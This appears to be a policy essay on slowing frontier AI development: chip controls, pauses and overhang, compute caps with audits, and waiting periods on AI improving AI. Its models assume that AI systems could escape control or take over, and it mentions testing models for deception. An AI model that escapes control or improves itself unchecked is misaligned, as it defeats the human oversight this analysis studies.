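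The model assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. If developers also want more capable AI for its own sake, a large lead won't make them as cautious as the model predicts. Most importantly for chip controls, the model treats the leader as a single developer, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another, and restricting China doesn't relieve that pressure. Amodei answers in the ChinaTalk interview that one law can bind all the US companies, while no law can bind both the United States and China. On that view, the lead gives Congress room to regulate, but little changes if Congress doesn't do so.

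In a summary of the work, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen doubts that price changes alone are a promising way to improve safety, and the modest effects in the table support that view. Jensen favours discounts for developers who pass a safety audit. Export licences could work similarly. The January rule already makes some chip sales depend on tests of the hardware and checks on its users, and a future rule could also require safety tests of the models that buyers train.

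### If the lead goes on speed, or the rival races harder

So far, US companies have used most of their lead to move faster. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as before, and safety gets a small share of the company's research compute. The lead is much shorter than the two years Amodei imagined, so using a quarter of it for caution, as in his example, would now give companies only one or two months. Still, Parrack points out that OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. The United States stayed ahead despite those delays, which suggests it could also stay ahead through at least a short planned one.

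China might also respond by racing harder. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the belief, which it places behind the controls, that whoever builds human-level AI first wins everything. If Chinese leaders come to share that belief and see the controls as an attempt to contain China, they will have more reason to put state money into frontier AI and less reason to slow down when the United States does. Epoch AI sees signs of a stronger push towards human-level AI in China's latest Five-Year Plan, but doesn't attribute this to the controls.

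Nvidia argues that controls also create customers for Huawei, its main Chinese competitor. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei accepts that China will probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but he thinks this will be too late to matter because the critical period will be over by 2030. Epoch AI also thinks the compute gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, and is less sure about the longer run. A lead from chip controls is therefore temporary. If the United States uses those years to speed up AI development, it may later face a rival that makes its own advanced chips, which would make an international limit on compute much harder to enforce.

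## Pauses and what happens when they end

A developer with a lead can use some of it to pause. Anthropic did this on a small scale in November 2026, when it put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, and was not reacting to an incident. The benefit of a pause depends on what it stops, because everything else keeps accumulating until the pause ends.

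### Three things a pause can stop

| What stops | What keeps accumulating | What developers can do as soon as the pause ends |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Chips, better algorithms, improvements to existing models, safety knowledge | Train a much larger model with all the new methods |
| All capability research | Chips, and safety knowledge if the terms allow it | Run larger experiments and training runs, using old methods |
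| Growth of compute | Better algorithms, safety knowledge | Order chips, then wait for factories and data centres |

Anthropic's delay stopped one large training run, but its researchers could still test methods and improve their existing models. MIRI's draft treaty would stop large runs and much of the research behind them. Leicht's *Press Play To Continue* describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would instead ban the construction of data centres. Under such a ban, capability research would continue on existing chips. If better algorithms supply about 46 percent of capability growth, as *Efficiency vs Capability* estimates, progress would slow to less than half its usual pace.

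### Why six weeks may gain only two or three days

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 1 December 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that if a company delays a pretraining run by six weeks while its other research continues, dangerous capabilities arrive a median of two to three days later. Lifland thinks the project's model slightly underestimates how much later they would arrive.

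A company that starts a training run six weeks late has better methods and more chips by then. If efficiency triples every year and compute doubles every six months, the late run has about a third more effective compute than the planned run would have had. The new model comes out late, but it is about as good as any model trained at that date would have been. The company does lose the research that the model would have helped with during those six weeks. If research ran 5 to 7 percent slower without it, the lasting loss would be two to three days. Lifland's figure comes from a fuller forecasting model, but this simple calculation shows how nearly all of a six-week delay can disappear.

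*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes the same problem in a longer-lasting limit. It responds to a suggestion by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies agree on limits to pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Companies would cross each limit only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Larsen and colleagues support the idea but warn that it would create an overhang of unused algorithms. When the limit ended, or when one company broke it, capability could quickly return to near its old trend. They would prefer to limit research on pretraining algorithms as well.

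A limit on pretraining also leaves companies free to improve models afterwards through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. If those are scores on the Epoch index, as seems likely, the gap equals more than a year of progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to Pachocki. Kaplan is open to shared limits but thinks a limit based on loss alone has drawbacks. One drawback, Lorica reports, is that companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

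Anthropic's delay may still be worthwhile. Its main purpose was to prepare for the next model rather than slow the whole field, and nobody can steal the model's weights before it is trained. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's estimate suggests that the delay will do little harm to Anthropic's long-run position, although the company may lose customers while it waits. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to alignment and safety. In the earlier illustration, moving a tenth of the capability staff did more for safety than a delay of a few days could.

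### Whether progress catches up

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, sets out in *Cruxes for overhang* what determines whether a pause leads to a surge. It defines an overhang as how much leading laboratories could quickly increase their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and the rules let them. A limit on training compute leads to a surge only if progress can largely catch up to where it would have been, and either the limit ends suddenly or developers evade it.

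The table applies the first condition to the earlier illustration, in which dangerous capability is three years away and adequate safety is five years away. In this case, all capability research stops for two years, starting now, while safety research continues at its usual pace.

| After the pause | Years to dangerous capability | Time between the end of the pause and the danger | Years to adequate safety |
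|---|---|---|---|
| Progress resumes at the old rate | 5.0 | 3 years | 5.0 |
| Progress recovers half the lost ground | 4.0 | 2 years | 5.0 |
| Progress catches up completely | 3.0 | 1 year | 5.0 |

If developers catch up completely after the pause, it gains nothing and has a drawback. They go through three years' worth of new models in one year, so safety researchers have a third of the usual time to learn from each. AI Impacts thinks this matters because time is probably most useful near the end, when researchers have powerful models to study and a clearer idea of the danger.

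AI Impacts expects the outcome to fall between these extremes. A company learns from each training run how to do the next, so it can't skip several sizes and expect the largest run to go well. Better models also bring in revenue, investment, staff and useful data, all of which a pause delays. AI Impacts also doubts that companies kept from larger training runs would make much faster progress on algorithms. Spending figures support this doubt. Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and moving that tenth to experiments would speed up the search for better methods by only about 5 percent, assuming the speed of the search grows as experiment compute to the power of 0.45.

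The second condition depends on politics. A limit can expire on a fixed date, a court can strike it down, or a government can drop it after a rival's breakthrough. If the limit rises gradually, developers can't use the overhang all at once. AI Impacts therefore advises anyone designing a ceiling on training runs to plan how it will end. Catch-up also matters much less if the limit lasts. In the illustration, a five-year pause would give safety researchers the time they need even if capability caught up as soon as the pause ended, provided they could do all their work without newer models.

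Larsen and colleagues point out that almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. Even a cap on capability compute, which Dean and Larsen expect could gain about a year, leaves chips that a company could switch back to research. They think an overhang makes a pause harmful on balance only if the damage from faster progress later outweighs the benefit of the extra serial time.

### Overhang in other technologies

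AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for historical cases in which a technology progressed steadily, paused because of an outside cause, and then grew rapidly back to its old trend, made possible by better inputs. It found no good example in several hundred graphs of technological progress, drawn from a database of 135 technologies and 21 case studies.

The closest example of an overhang was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and, apart from a new record in 1947, did not really resume until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and in 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record. Two years of very fast progress followed, but speeds did not quite reach the old trend, and another pause came soon after. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*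 suggests the US navy between the world wars as another partial example, but says that the underlying dynamics seem different and that the conclusion stands.

Optical cables showed the expected pattern more clearly, but their pause had a technical cause. Engineers needed to make three changes at once to reach the next generation, while earlier generations had mostly needed one. Nuclear power is a useful comparison because nobody expects it to catch up with its earlier trend. Its supporters hope that lighter regulation would make new plants up to ten times cheaper, returning costs to their 1960s level. If the 1960s trend had continued to the present, plants would be a million times cheaper.

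AI Impacts offers three explanations for the lack of examples and calls them speculative. Governments rarely lift a ban completely. Bans also drive away investors and talented people, who may not return. Restricting an industry that is a major buyer of an input also slows progress in that input. Land speed cars used almost none of the world's jet engines, whereas AI companies are among the main buyers of advanced chips.

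How well these explanations apply to AI depends on how long the pause lasts and what it forbids. A six-week delay doesn't drive investors away or stop anyone from building chips. If a longer pause lets companies keep serving customers, they still have revenue and a reason to buy chips. A ten-year ban is much closer to the historical cases. The claim that bans rarely end cleanly also has exceptions. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* divides past moratoriums into those that governments or scientists quickly lifted and those that became indefinite bans. It lists the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA and the 2014 moratorium on research that makes pathogens more dangerous among those quickly lifted. Biologists lifted the 1974 moratorium within about a year, but they replaced it with the Asilomar guidelines. AI Impacts concludes that overhang is plausible but should not be the default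 expectation, which seems right for long bans and too reassuring for short ones.

### Gan's model of a pause

Gan models the final stretch of AI development in enough detail to show where catch-up comes from. It starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. Capability, F, runs from 0 to 1 over this stretch, which takes 18 months at full speed. It grows according to:

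pace of capability = φ(F) × (x × K)^0.5

K is the laboratory's total compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share that goes to capability research. The factor φ(F) reflects how much the laboratory's own models help, and it rises tenfold over the 18 months. Progress therefore starts slowly and speeds up so much that the laboratory covers the second half of the capability range in the last three months.

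Safety knowledge, S, grows according to:

knowledge gained per month = a × 0.086 × (0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 0.05))

Here s is the share of compute for safety research, normally 5 percent, and a is the productivity of that research, which Gan takes to be 1 in the central case. Half of normal learning needs no dedicated compute, because a laboratory also learns from watching the models it has released. The other half depends on dedicated compute, which has diminishing returns. Raising the safety share from 5 to 100 percent makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

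The two combine in an equation for the danger of catastrophe:

danger per month = (h + k × pace of capability) × e^(−S)

The term h is the danger the current model poses each month, because it could escape control. The term k is the danger from each step up in capability, when a laboratory trains a model whose properties nobody knows. Both rise with capability, and in Gan's scenario they contribute equally at full speed. Adding 0.69 to safety knowledge halves both.

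A slowdown affects the two dangers differently. If a laboratory takes twice as long to make the same gains, it faces the monthly danger for twice as many months, while the total danger from steps stays the same. A pause stops the steps, but the current model remains a danger. Going slower can therefore increase the total risk unless somebody uses the extra time to learn.

### What the spare compute does

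Compute quadruples during a one-year pause, so the laboratory can then repeat its original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, which frees three eighths for other uses. It reaches every level of capability exactly 12 months late.

If the laboratory puts half of its compute back into capability research after a pause, it makes up some of the lost time. Solving Gan's equation for a one-year pause at the start gives a finish after 23.2 months instead of 18, a delay of only about five months. The laboratory resumes at twice the speed it would have had at the same capability level without the pause. By the end it is only about a third faster, because it is less far behind the original schedule and compute has had less extra time to grow. It gets through the dangerous second half of the capability range in about two months instead of three.

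If safety research gets the spare compute, the same growth in chips reduces the danger. The table shows Gan's results at the central productivity.

| What the laboratory does | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No pause | 75% |
| Moves research compute to safety for a year, then returns half of all compute to capability research | 20% |
| Moves research compute to safety for a year, then gives capability research an eighth and customers the spare compute | 15% |
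| Puts all compute into safety for a year, then gives capability research an eighth and customers the spare compute | 9% |
| Puts all compute into safety for a year, then gives capability research an eighth and safety the rest | 2% |

The 20 percent case also starts its pause six weeks later than the others, which accounts for some of the difference. Most of the fall from 75 percent comes from using the pause for safety research. Changing how the laboratory divides its compute afterwards has a smaller absolute effect, but it still cuts the risk from 9 to 2 percent in the last two rows.

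The surge itself isn't harmful in this model. Even if safety research achieves nothing, a one-year pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the laboratory spends fewer months with each of the later, more dangerous AI models. This result depends on the assumption that a step up in capability is equally dangerous whether it takes a week or a month. If hurried steps are more dangerous, as people who worry about overhang believe, a surge could increase the risk. The model also leaves out any benefit from giving governments and the public time to adapt to each new AI model.

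### The judgements behind 75 and 8 percent

The 75 percent figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, not from a measurement. The project also judged that a system of outside safety assessments and government risk limits would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 40 percent. Gan treats that system as equivalent to a 12-month pause without compute growth, and calculates that a month of ordinary safety research must remove 8.3 percent of all later danger to give the same result. Nobody has measured this rate, so Gan asks what a regulator could promise if the true figure is lower.

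Gan's regulator promises to keep danger to about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies, and to delay no level of capability by more than 12 months. The limit is 12 months because the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need about a year to catch a leader that stopped. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's mere existence would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. With all compute and the central productivity value, each halving takes just under three months, for a total of about 17 months.

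The laboratory has 30 months, in which it must also develop the models. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, the laboratory cannot keep both promises under any policy. One policy is to spend a year on safety research alone, then return to the original path with all spare compute going to safety. This works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At 69 percent, it leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent for development at full speed under the central assumption.

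Other forecasts are much lower. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. If the risk at full speed were 25 percent, and the ceiling fell in proportion, the same policy would leave a risk of a little under 2 percent. The proportional benefit therefore depends little on the 75 percent figure, but it does depend on the guess about how productive safety research is.

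The assumption that compute keeps doubling every six months is harder to accept, because customers get nothing for 30 months in the 8 percent case and few investors would pay for new chips on those terms. Gan also describes a policy with smaller losses for customers, in which the laboratory does only safety research for seven and a half months and then gives customers 39 percent of its compute. Customers lose about half of the value they would have received over two years, but only 4 percent over five years. This policy also leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, but it keeps to the promised ceiling only if safety research is at least as productive as Gan assumes in the central case.

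### Early or late

Amodei argues that today's models teach safety researchers far more than those of 2023 did, and stronger models may teach them more still. That is a reason to pause later. Gan weighs it against the danger of waiting with a simple rule for short pauses, which leaves out the growth of compute:

value of a month's pause = knowledge gained × danger still ahead − danger of waiting

A pause helps a lot at the start of the 18 months, when the current model is fairly safe and nearly all the danger is still ahead. By month 16, the current model is itself dangerous and little development remains for a pause to make safer, so a pause with the usual amount of safety research does more harm than good.

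A late pause may produce more knowledge per month, because researchers can study stronger models, and that knowledge has less time to go out of date. The table shows Gan's results for a 12-month pause in which research compute moves to safety, followed by a return to the original path.

| How much more the strongest models teach | Old knowledge that still works at the end | Best month to start | Fall in the chance of catastrophe if the pause starts at once | Same, at the best month |
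|---|---|---|---|---|
| No more | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as much | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| No more | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as much | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting clearly helps only if researchers can learn much more from later models and early lessons also lose much of their value. Even then, starting at month 9 instead of immediately lowers the final risk only from 30 to 27 percent. A regulator who plans to wait also has to recognise the right moment, and three quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last three months. Starting too early therefore seems less harmful than starting too late.

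The ceiling on monthly danger further limits when a pause can start, because a pause can't undo an earlier breach. Under the assumptions in the table's last row, with a ceiling three times as high as Gan's, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 satisfy both promises. During an earlier pause, researchers learn too little of lasting value to protect the final models, and a later pause starts after the danger has passed the ceiling.

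### Why an agreed pause gets harder to keep

If several countries pause together, growing compute also lets a country that cheats advance faster. *Agreements Have a Clock*, also by Gan, supposes that one country secretly resumes development during an agreed pause. If a country six months behind resumes at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch the halted leader. If it resumes after two years, it needs less than six months, because it has many more chips by then. Its rival therefore has less time to notice and respond, and both countries must spend more on monitoring to deter cheating.

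In Gan's example, this monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth after about 19 months. If both countries also commit to matching safety research, and can check that the other does, the agreement lasts more than 25 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to nearly 32 months. The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a five-year pause, so it would need much better terms than these.

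The response time shrinks because chips accumulate. An agreement that also stopped the growth of compute would avoid most of this and leave less compute for a surge when the agreement ended, but it would also remove the spare compute that Gan's single laboratory uses for safety. Growing compute is useful during a one-year pause inside one country if the rules direct it to safety research, but it is probably more of a threat than a help during a long pause between rivals.

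### Carlsmith's case and Leicht's objection

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that developers who lack the time to make each new stage of AI safe will fail, even when AI systems do most of the alignment research. Carlsmith thinks that people who oppose all restraint, but admit that survival might require it, are in effect planning to die if it does. Carlsmith's main recommendation is to "build the brakes" by developing the ability to slow down in case stronger evidence shows this is necessary.

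A developer in the lead can slow down without anyone else's agreement, but only for as long as its lead lasts. Longer restraint requires several developers or countries to slow down together, and Carlsmith argues that this may be easier than people think. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of extinction if your country rushes ahead alone, 60 percent if only its rival does, and 10 percent if neither does. If the rival is rushing, you have a reason to rush too. If the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk by 40 percentage points, so you have a strong reason to hold back too. Each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so expecting a race can cause one. Carlsmith also admits that restraint can backfire by concentrating power, helping authoritarian states catch up or building up an overhang.

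Leicht (2026) writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that halting AI and resuming later from a worse position "seems like a blunder". He argues more fully in *Press Play To Continue* that the present situation is unusually fortunate. Developers discovered the key methods about as early as chips allowed, so there is little overhang. Several private companies share the lead, and democracies control most of the supply chain. If the United States paused alone, chips, money and talent would eventually move elsewhere, and development might restart without these advantages. A treaty could prevent that, but Leicht expects politicians to pass a domestic pause, which is easier, and postpone the international agreement.

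*Contra Leicht on AI pauses* objects that Leicht treats a pause as drawing again at random from a fixed set of possible futures. That comparison seems wrong for a short pause. After six weeks or even a year, mostly the same companies would resume with mostly the same suppliers, and they would know more about safety. It fits a decade-long pause much better, especially one that bankrupts the leading companies.

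The size of the overhang also depends on what a pause stops. A pause in training or research while chips accumulate would create the overhang that Leicht is glad to have avoided. The data-centre ban that *Press Play To Continue* argues against would create a smaller overhang than a halt to training runs, at least in the country that adopts it. But developers can build the data centres somewhere else, which is the other weakness Leicht identifies.

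Whether a pause ends in a worse position depends on what safety researchers learn during it and how much of the lead is left. Gan's one-year pause uses up all the time that the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need to catch up, so any error in that estimate could make Leicht right. Lifland accepts that risk. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If negotiations fail, the project wants development to resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Lifland doubts that one or two years would be enough to solve alignment with high confidence, so the project emphasizes an international deal.

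Leicht and Carlsmith disagree less than the word "blunder" suggests. Leicht supports being able to slow AI development when it outruns security and institutions, which is much like Carlsmith's brakes. Leicht also warns that if nobody prepares careful methods, frightened politicians will use blunt ones, such as closing a lab or ordering companies to use all their compute for customers. In Gan's scenario, that last order would halve how fast a lab learns about safety, whereas moving the research compute to safety would more than double it.

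## Limits on compute and AI labour inside laboratories

Governments could also regulate how a laboratory uses its own compute. Such rules can slow capability research without restricting safety research, and can even give safety research more chips. The two main proposals are caps on the compute used for capability research and waiting periods before a new model may do capability research. Both require someone to distinguish capability research from safety research inside companies that can gain from blurring the difference.

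### Capability compute caps

In its August 2026 example, the AI Futures Project would require companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. In November, Dean and Larsen proposed a looser cap of 15 percent, starting in January 2027. The table gives the full breakdown from their two hypothetical company reports, next to the August shares.

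| Use of compute | Dean and Larsen, no pacing | Dean and Larsen, with pacing | AI Futures Project, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% | 70% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% | Not listed |
| Capability research | 66% | 20% | 5% |
| Safety and other research | 4% | 11% | 25% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% | Not listed |

In the made-up reports, capability research loses 46 percentage points, of which customers gain 32 and safety and other research only 7. Even this shift could help a lot. Under the equations in Gan's model of a pause, capability research would run at about 55 percent of its old pace, and safety researchers would learn about 30 percent faster if they got the whole 11 percent.

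Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that the 15 percent cap would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by a year. The delay isn't longer partly because compute keeps growing. Lowering capability research's share of compute from 66 to 15 percent cuts the compute it gets 4.4-fold. If a laboratory's total compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, capability research is back to its original amount of compute after about 13 months. From then on, it has the compute it would otherwise have had 13 months earlier. In Gan's model, a cap of this size can't delay any level of capability by more than about 13 months, however long the cap lasts.

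A cap on the amount of compute, rather than on the share, would not weaken in this way. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests either allowing no compute for capability research or limiting it to a tenth of what a company was spending on compute at the end of 2026. Under the second option, capability compute stays fixed while the rest of the company grows, so the delay keeps getting longer. But the chips that can't be used for capability research also accumulate, which creates a larger overhang when the cap ends.

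Dean and Larsen think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to set up something more durable, such as an international agreement.

### Checking how a company uses its chips

A cap is only useful if outsiders can check it. Dean and Larsen propose that each company keep a record of every job that runs on its chips. The record would show who started the job, what kind of chip it used and for how long. For a research job, it would also include the code and data. For a job that runs a finished model, it would show whether the output goes into later training.

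The company would then convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and classify each job as capability research or something else. AI would do some of the sorting and people would do the rest. About every two weeks, the company would publish the totals with an error estimate, and an independent auditor would verify them. Each report would also describe perhaps 30 projects chosen at random from those the company had classed as non-capability work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

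Random samples could catch large-scale cheating quickly. If a tenth of the supposedly harmless compute were going to capability research, the 30 sampled projects would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one capability project. If the share were 2 percent, the chance would be 45 percent, but it would approach certainty over a few reports. Recognising a capability project is harder, because the company that disguised it also writes its description.

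Dean and Larsen don't think the basic audit procedure would withstand a company under strong pressure to cheat. With extra measures, they argue, auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a laboratory under a 15 percent cap might be using 21 percent, which would shorten the maximum delay by about three months. Tighter caps need more accurate audits, because under a 5 percent cap the same error would more than double capability compute and shorten the delay by nearly seven months.

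Besides misclassified work, they worry most about chips that never appear in the company's records. A company could also get help from its customers, for example by buying training data that an outside firm produced with the company's own model. The August proposal therefore bars companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. It relies on whistleblowers, harsh penalties, and auditors who have the same access as privileged employees.

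Companies would have more reason to be accurate if a false report had legal consequences. Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the safety documents California law already requires and moving to financial disclosures or a dedicated law as soon as possible. They expect chief executives who could be liable for errors to check their companies' figures more carefully.

### Telling safety research from capability research

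Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define capability research precisely. They would count any job that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. This makes cheating harder, but it puts a lot of useful alignment work under the cap. Work on a new way to train models on human feedback, for instance, would have to share the same 15 percent with ordinary attempts to build a stronger model, and a company short of capability compute may well choose the stronger model.

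The August proposal is designed to avoid drawing this line. Companies would have to publish the results and most of the code from their required safety research, and auditors would mainly check that they had done so. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor. Companies could also meet the requirement by donating compute to safety nonprofits.

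How well a publication requirement deters capability research depends on how much a company values its secrets. It should work well on a leading laboratory that earns its revenue from being ahead, but much less well on a developer like DeepSeek, which already publishes detailed accounts of its methods. If a company did the research anyway, publication would give the results to everyone, including developers abroad. That is one reason the AI Futures Project would require publication of all AI research only under an international agreement.

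Requiring companies to publish their safety research can also make that research less useful. Researchers learn most about a production model by working with its real code and training methods, but a company won't want to use those in experiments if it has to publish them. It may study an older or simplified system instead, and the results may not apply to the production model.

To limit this problem, the AI Futures Project would start with a required safety share of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. Companies could withhold from publication any code that reveals a model's design, and ask auditors to approve other exceptions. The auditors would see everything and make sure that any capability advance became public. If the research proved useful, the required share could rise towards 25 percent. The project also takes seriously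 an alternative without publication, in which auditors confirm that the work is safety research and estimate how much its by-products would improve the company's models.

### How spillovers weaken a cap

The AI Futures Project assumes that using 25 percent of compute for safety research also speeds up capability progress, by as much as another 5 percent of compute for capability research would. This doubles capability research's effective share of compute from 5 percent to 10. If compute doubles every six months, the maximum delay then falls by six months, from about 22 months to 16.

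The spillover has such a large effect only because the cap is tight. If a laboratory still used 66 percent of its compute for capability research, the extra 5 percentage points would raise the total by less than a tenth.

The required safety research can still be worthwhile. Suppose capability research is capped at 5 percent of compute, and a regulator raises the safety share from 5 to 25 percent by taking compute from customers. Under Gan's equations, safety researchers would learn 62 percent faster. If a fifth of safety compute in effect works as capability research, capability progress would speed up by 29 percent, but safety researchers would still learn about a quarter more for each step in capability. That advantage would disappear only if the fraction reached about two thirds. Nobody has measured the true fraction, and it probably differs a lot between testing a model for deception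 and making AI research assistants more reliable.

### Whether customers or capability research should give up compute

A regulator who wants more safety research could take compute for it from either capability research or customers. Gan compares these options in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Safety research gets the same number of extra chips either way, but the side effects differ.

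If the compute for safety work comes from customers, each level of capability still arrives on its original date, but customers get less service in the meantime. If it comes from capability research, progress slows. Safety researchers then have more time to learn before each new level, but people are exposed to the danger of each existing model for longer. Customers also wait longer for better models and for the chips that become available once capability research is complete. Gan asks which source removes more danger per unit of service customers lose.

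Whether to take compute from customers or from capability research depends on how many of the freed chips customers can use afterwards. Customers start with 45 percent of all compute. In the central case, it is better to take compute from customers if they would end up with more than 63.5 percent, and from capability research if they would end up with less. If customers could use all the freed chips, they would end up with 95 percent, so the compute should come from them. If the chips were unsuited to serving customers, the customers' share would stay at 45 percent, and the compute should come from capability research.

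The threshold depends on how the laboratory initially divides its compute. When capability research already has a very large share, a small cut delays it little. Gan finds that if this share is above about 64 percent, capability research is the better source of compute even when customers could use every freed chip. In one frontier laboratory's accounts for 2026, at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Not all of that is capability research, but the figure suggests that real laboratories may be near or above the point where the compute should come from capability research.

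How much customers have already given up also matters, because each further loss hurts them more. If they lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18-month period, taking compute from them does less harm than taking it from capability research whenever they can use the freed chips. At three times that loss, taking compute from capability research does less harm, whatever happens to the chips.

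Gan's headline result uses the smaller loss, worth about two months of average service. The laboratory takes all the extra safety compute from customers and uses more of it early, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in a version where the danger starts lower. In both versions, the total danger over the period falls by nearly half. Like Gan's results for a pause, this reduction depends on guesses about how productive safety research is. The percentages come from a scenario built on judgements about risk and are not estimates of real probabilities.

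For a loss of this size, the best policy Gan tested that also slowed capability research did less than one percentage point better. If those guesses are right, a required safety share could do a lot of good without a cap, but 51 percent is still a terrible risk. In the same scenario, a one-year pause with research compute moved to safety reduced the risk to 20 percent or less, so the larger reductions require slower capability progress.

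### Waiting periods

Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable but wants a speed limit on AI that improves AI. He wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without people being involved or understanding the process. Under his proposal, a company could not use a model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days. A government agency could make that period much longer.

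Anthropic has started a 14-day trial that covers each model that advances the frontier and applies only to research aimed at improving capabilities. Häggström (2026) quotes the commitment in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The AI Futures Project prefers longer periods and suggested nine months in its August proposal. Westover suggests six months or a ban on using any model made after January 2026 for AI research.

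Two projections suggest that the shorter waiting periods would gain weeks or months rather than years.

| Waiting period | Projection by | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to a later milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Lifland | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks, to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 14 days | Gould and Bostock | Not given | 37 days, to superintelligence |
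| 60 days | Gould and Bostock | Not given | 126 days, to superintelligence |
| 60 to 90 days | Lifland | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months, to automation of nearly all white-collar work |

Lifland gives medians with wide uncertainty and generously assumes that the 60- to 90-day period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The other figures come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which also uses the AI Futures Project's model of how AI development speeds up, so the similar results don't confirm each other. Still, a 14-day wait before each new model looks more useful than Anthropic's six-week delay to a single training run, because the wait repeatedly slows the research itself. Lifland expects the six-week delay to gain only two or three days.

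Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are short because research continues with the best model that has already finished its wait, and that model is only slightly behind. Häggström, a critic of Anthropic, thinks 14 days is far too short. He had earlier compared Amodei's approach to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe thing is to stop, and he now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. Even if six more generations of Claude separated today's models from the most dangerous ones, a number he calls optimistic, six waits of 14 days would total only 84 days, and the actual delay would be shorter because research continues during each wait.

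### When each one slows progress

An example shows how the two restrictions differ. Suppose that each new model takes six months of research at today's pace and doubles that pace once researchers can use it. The table gives the months until each model arrives. The last column shows a cap that slows all research by the same proportion, set so that the fifth model arrives when it would under a two-month waiting period.

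| Model | No restriction | Two-month waiting period | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 | 7.7 |
| Second | 9.0 | 10.0 | 11.6 |
| Third | 10.5 | 12.5 | 13.5 |
| Fourth | 11.3 | 14.0 | 14.5 |
| Fifth | 11.6 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

The waiting period doesn't delay the first model, because there is no newer model to withhold yet. It then adds more delay with each generation. The fourth and fifth models are 11 days apart without any restriction, 15 days apart under the cap, and a month apart under the waiting period. Half of the cap's total delay comes before the first model arrives.

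The AI Futures Project's main objection to a constant cap is that most of the extra time comes while AI is still fairly weak. The project thinks extra time is worth more later, when moving too fast is more dangerous and researchers have more capable AI to help with alignment and governance. A waiting period puts its delay closer to that stage. It also slows development most if AI is speeding up its own progress fastest. Someone who doubts that this will happen has less reason to object, since the rule would then cause little delay.

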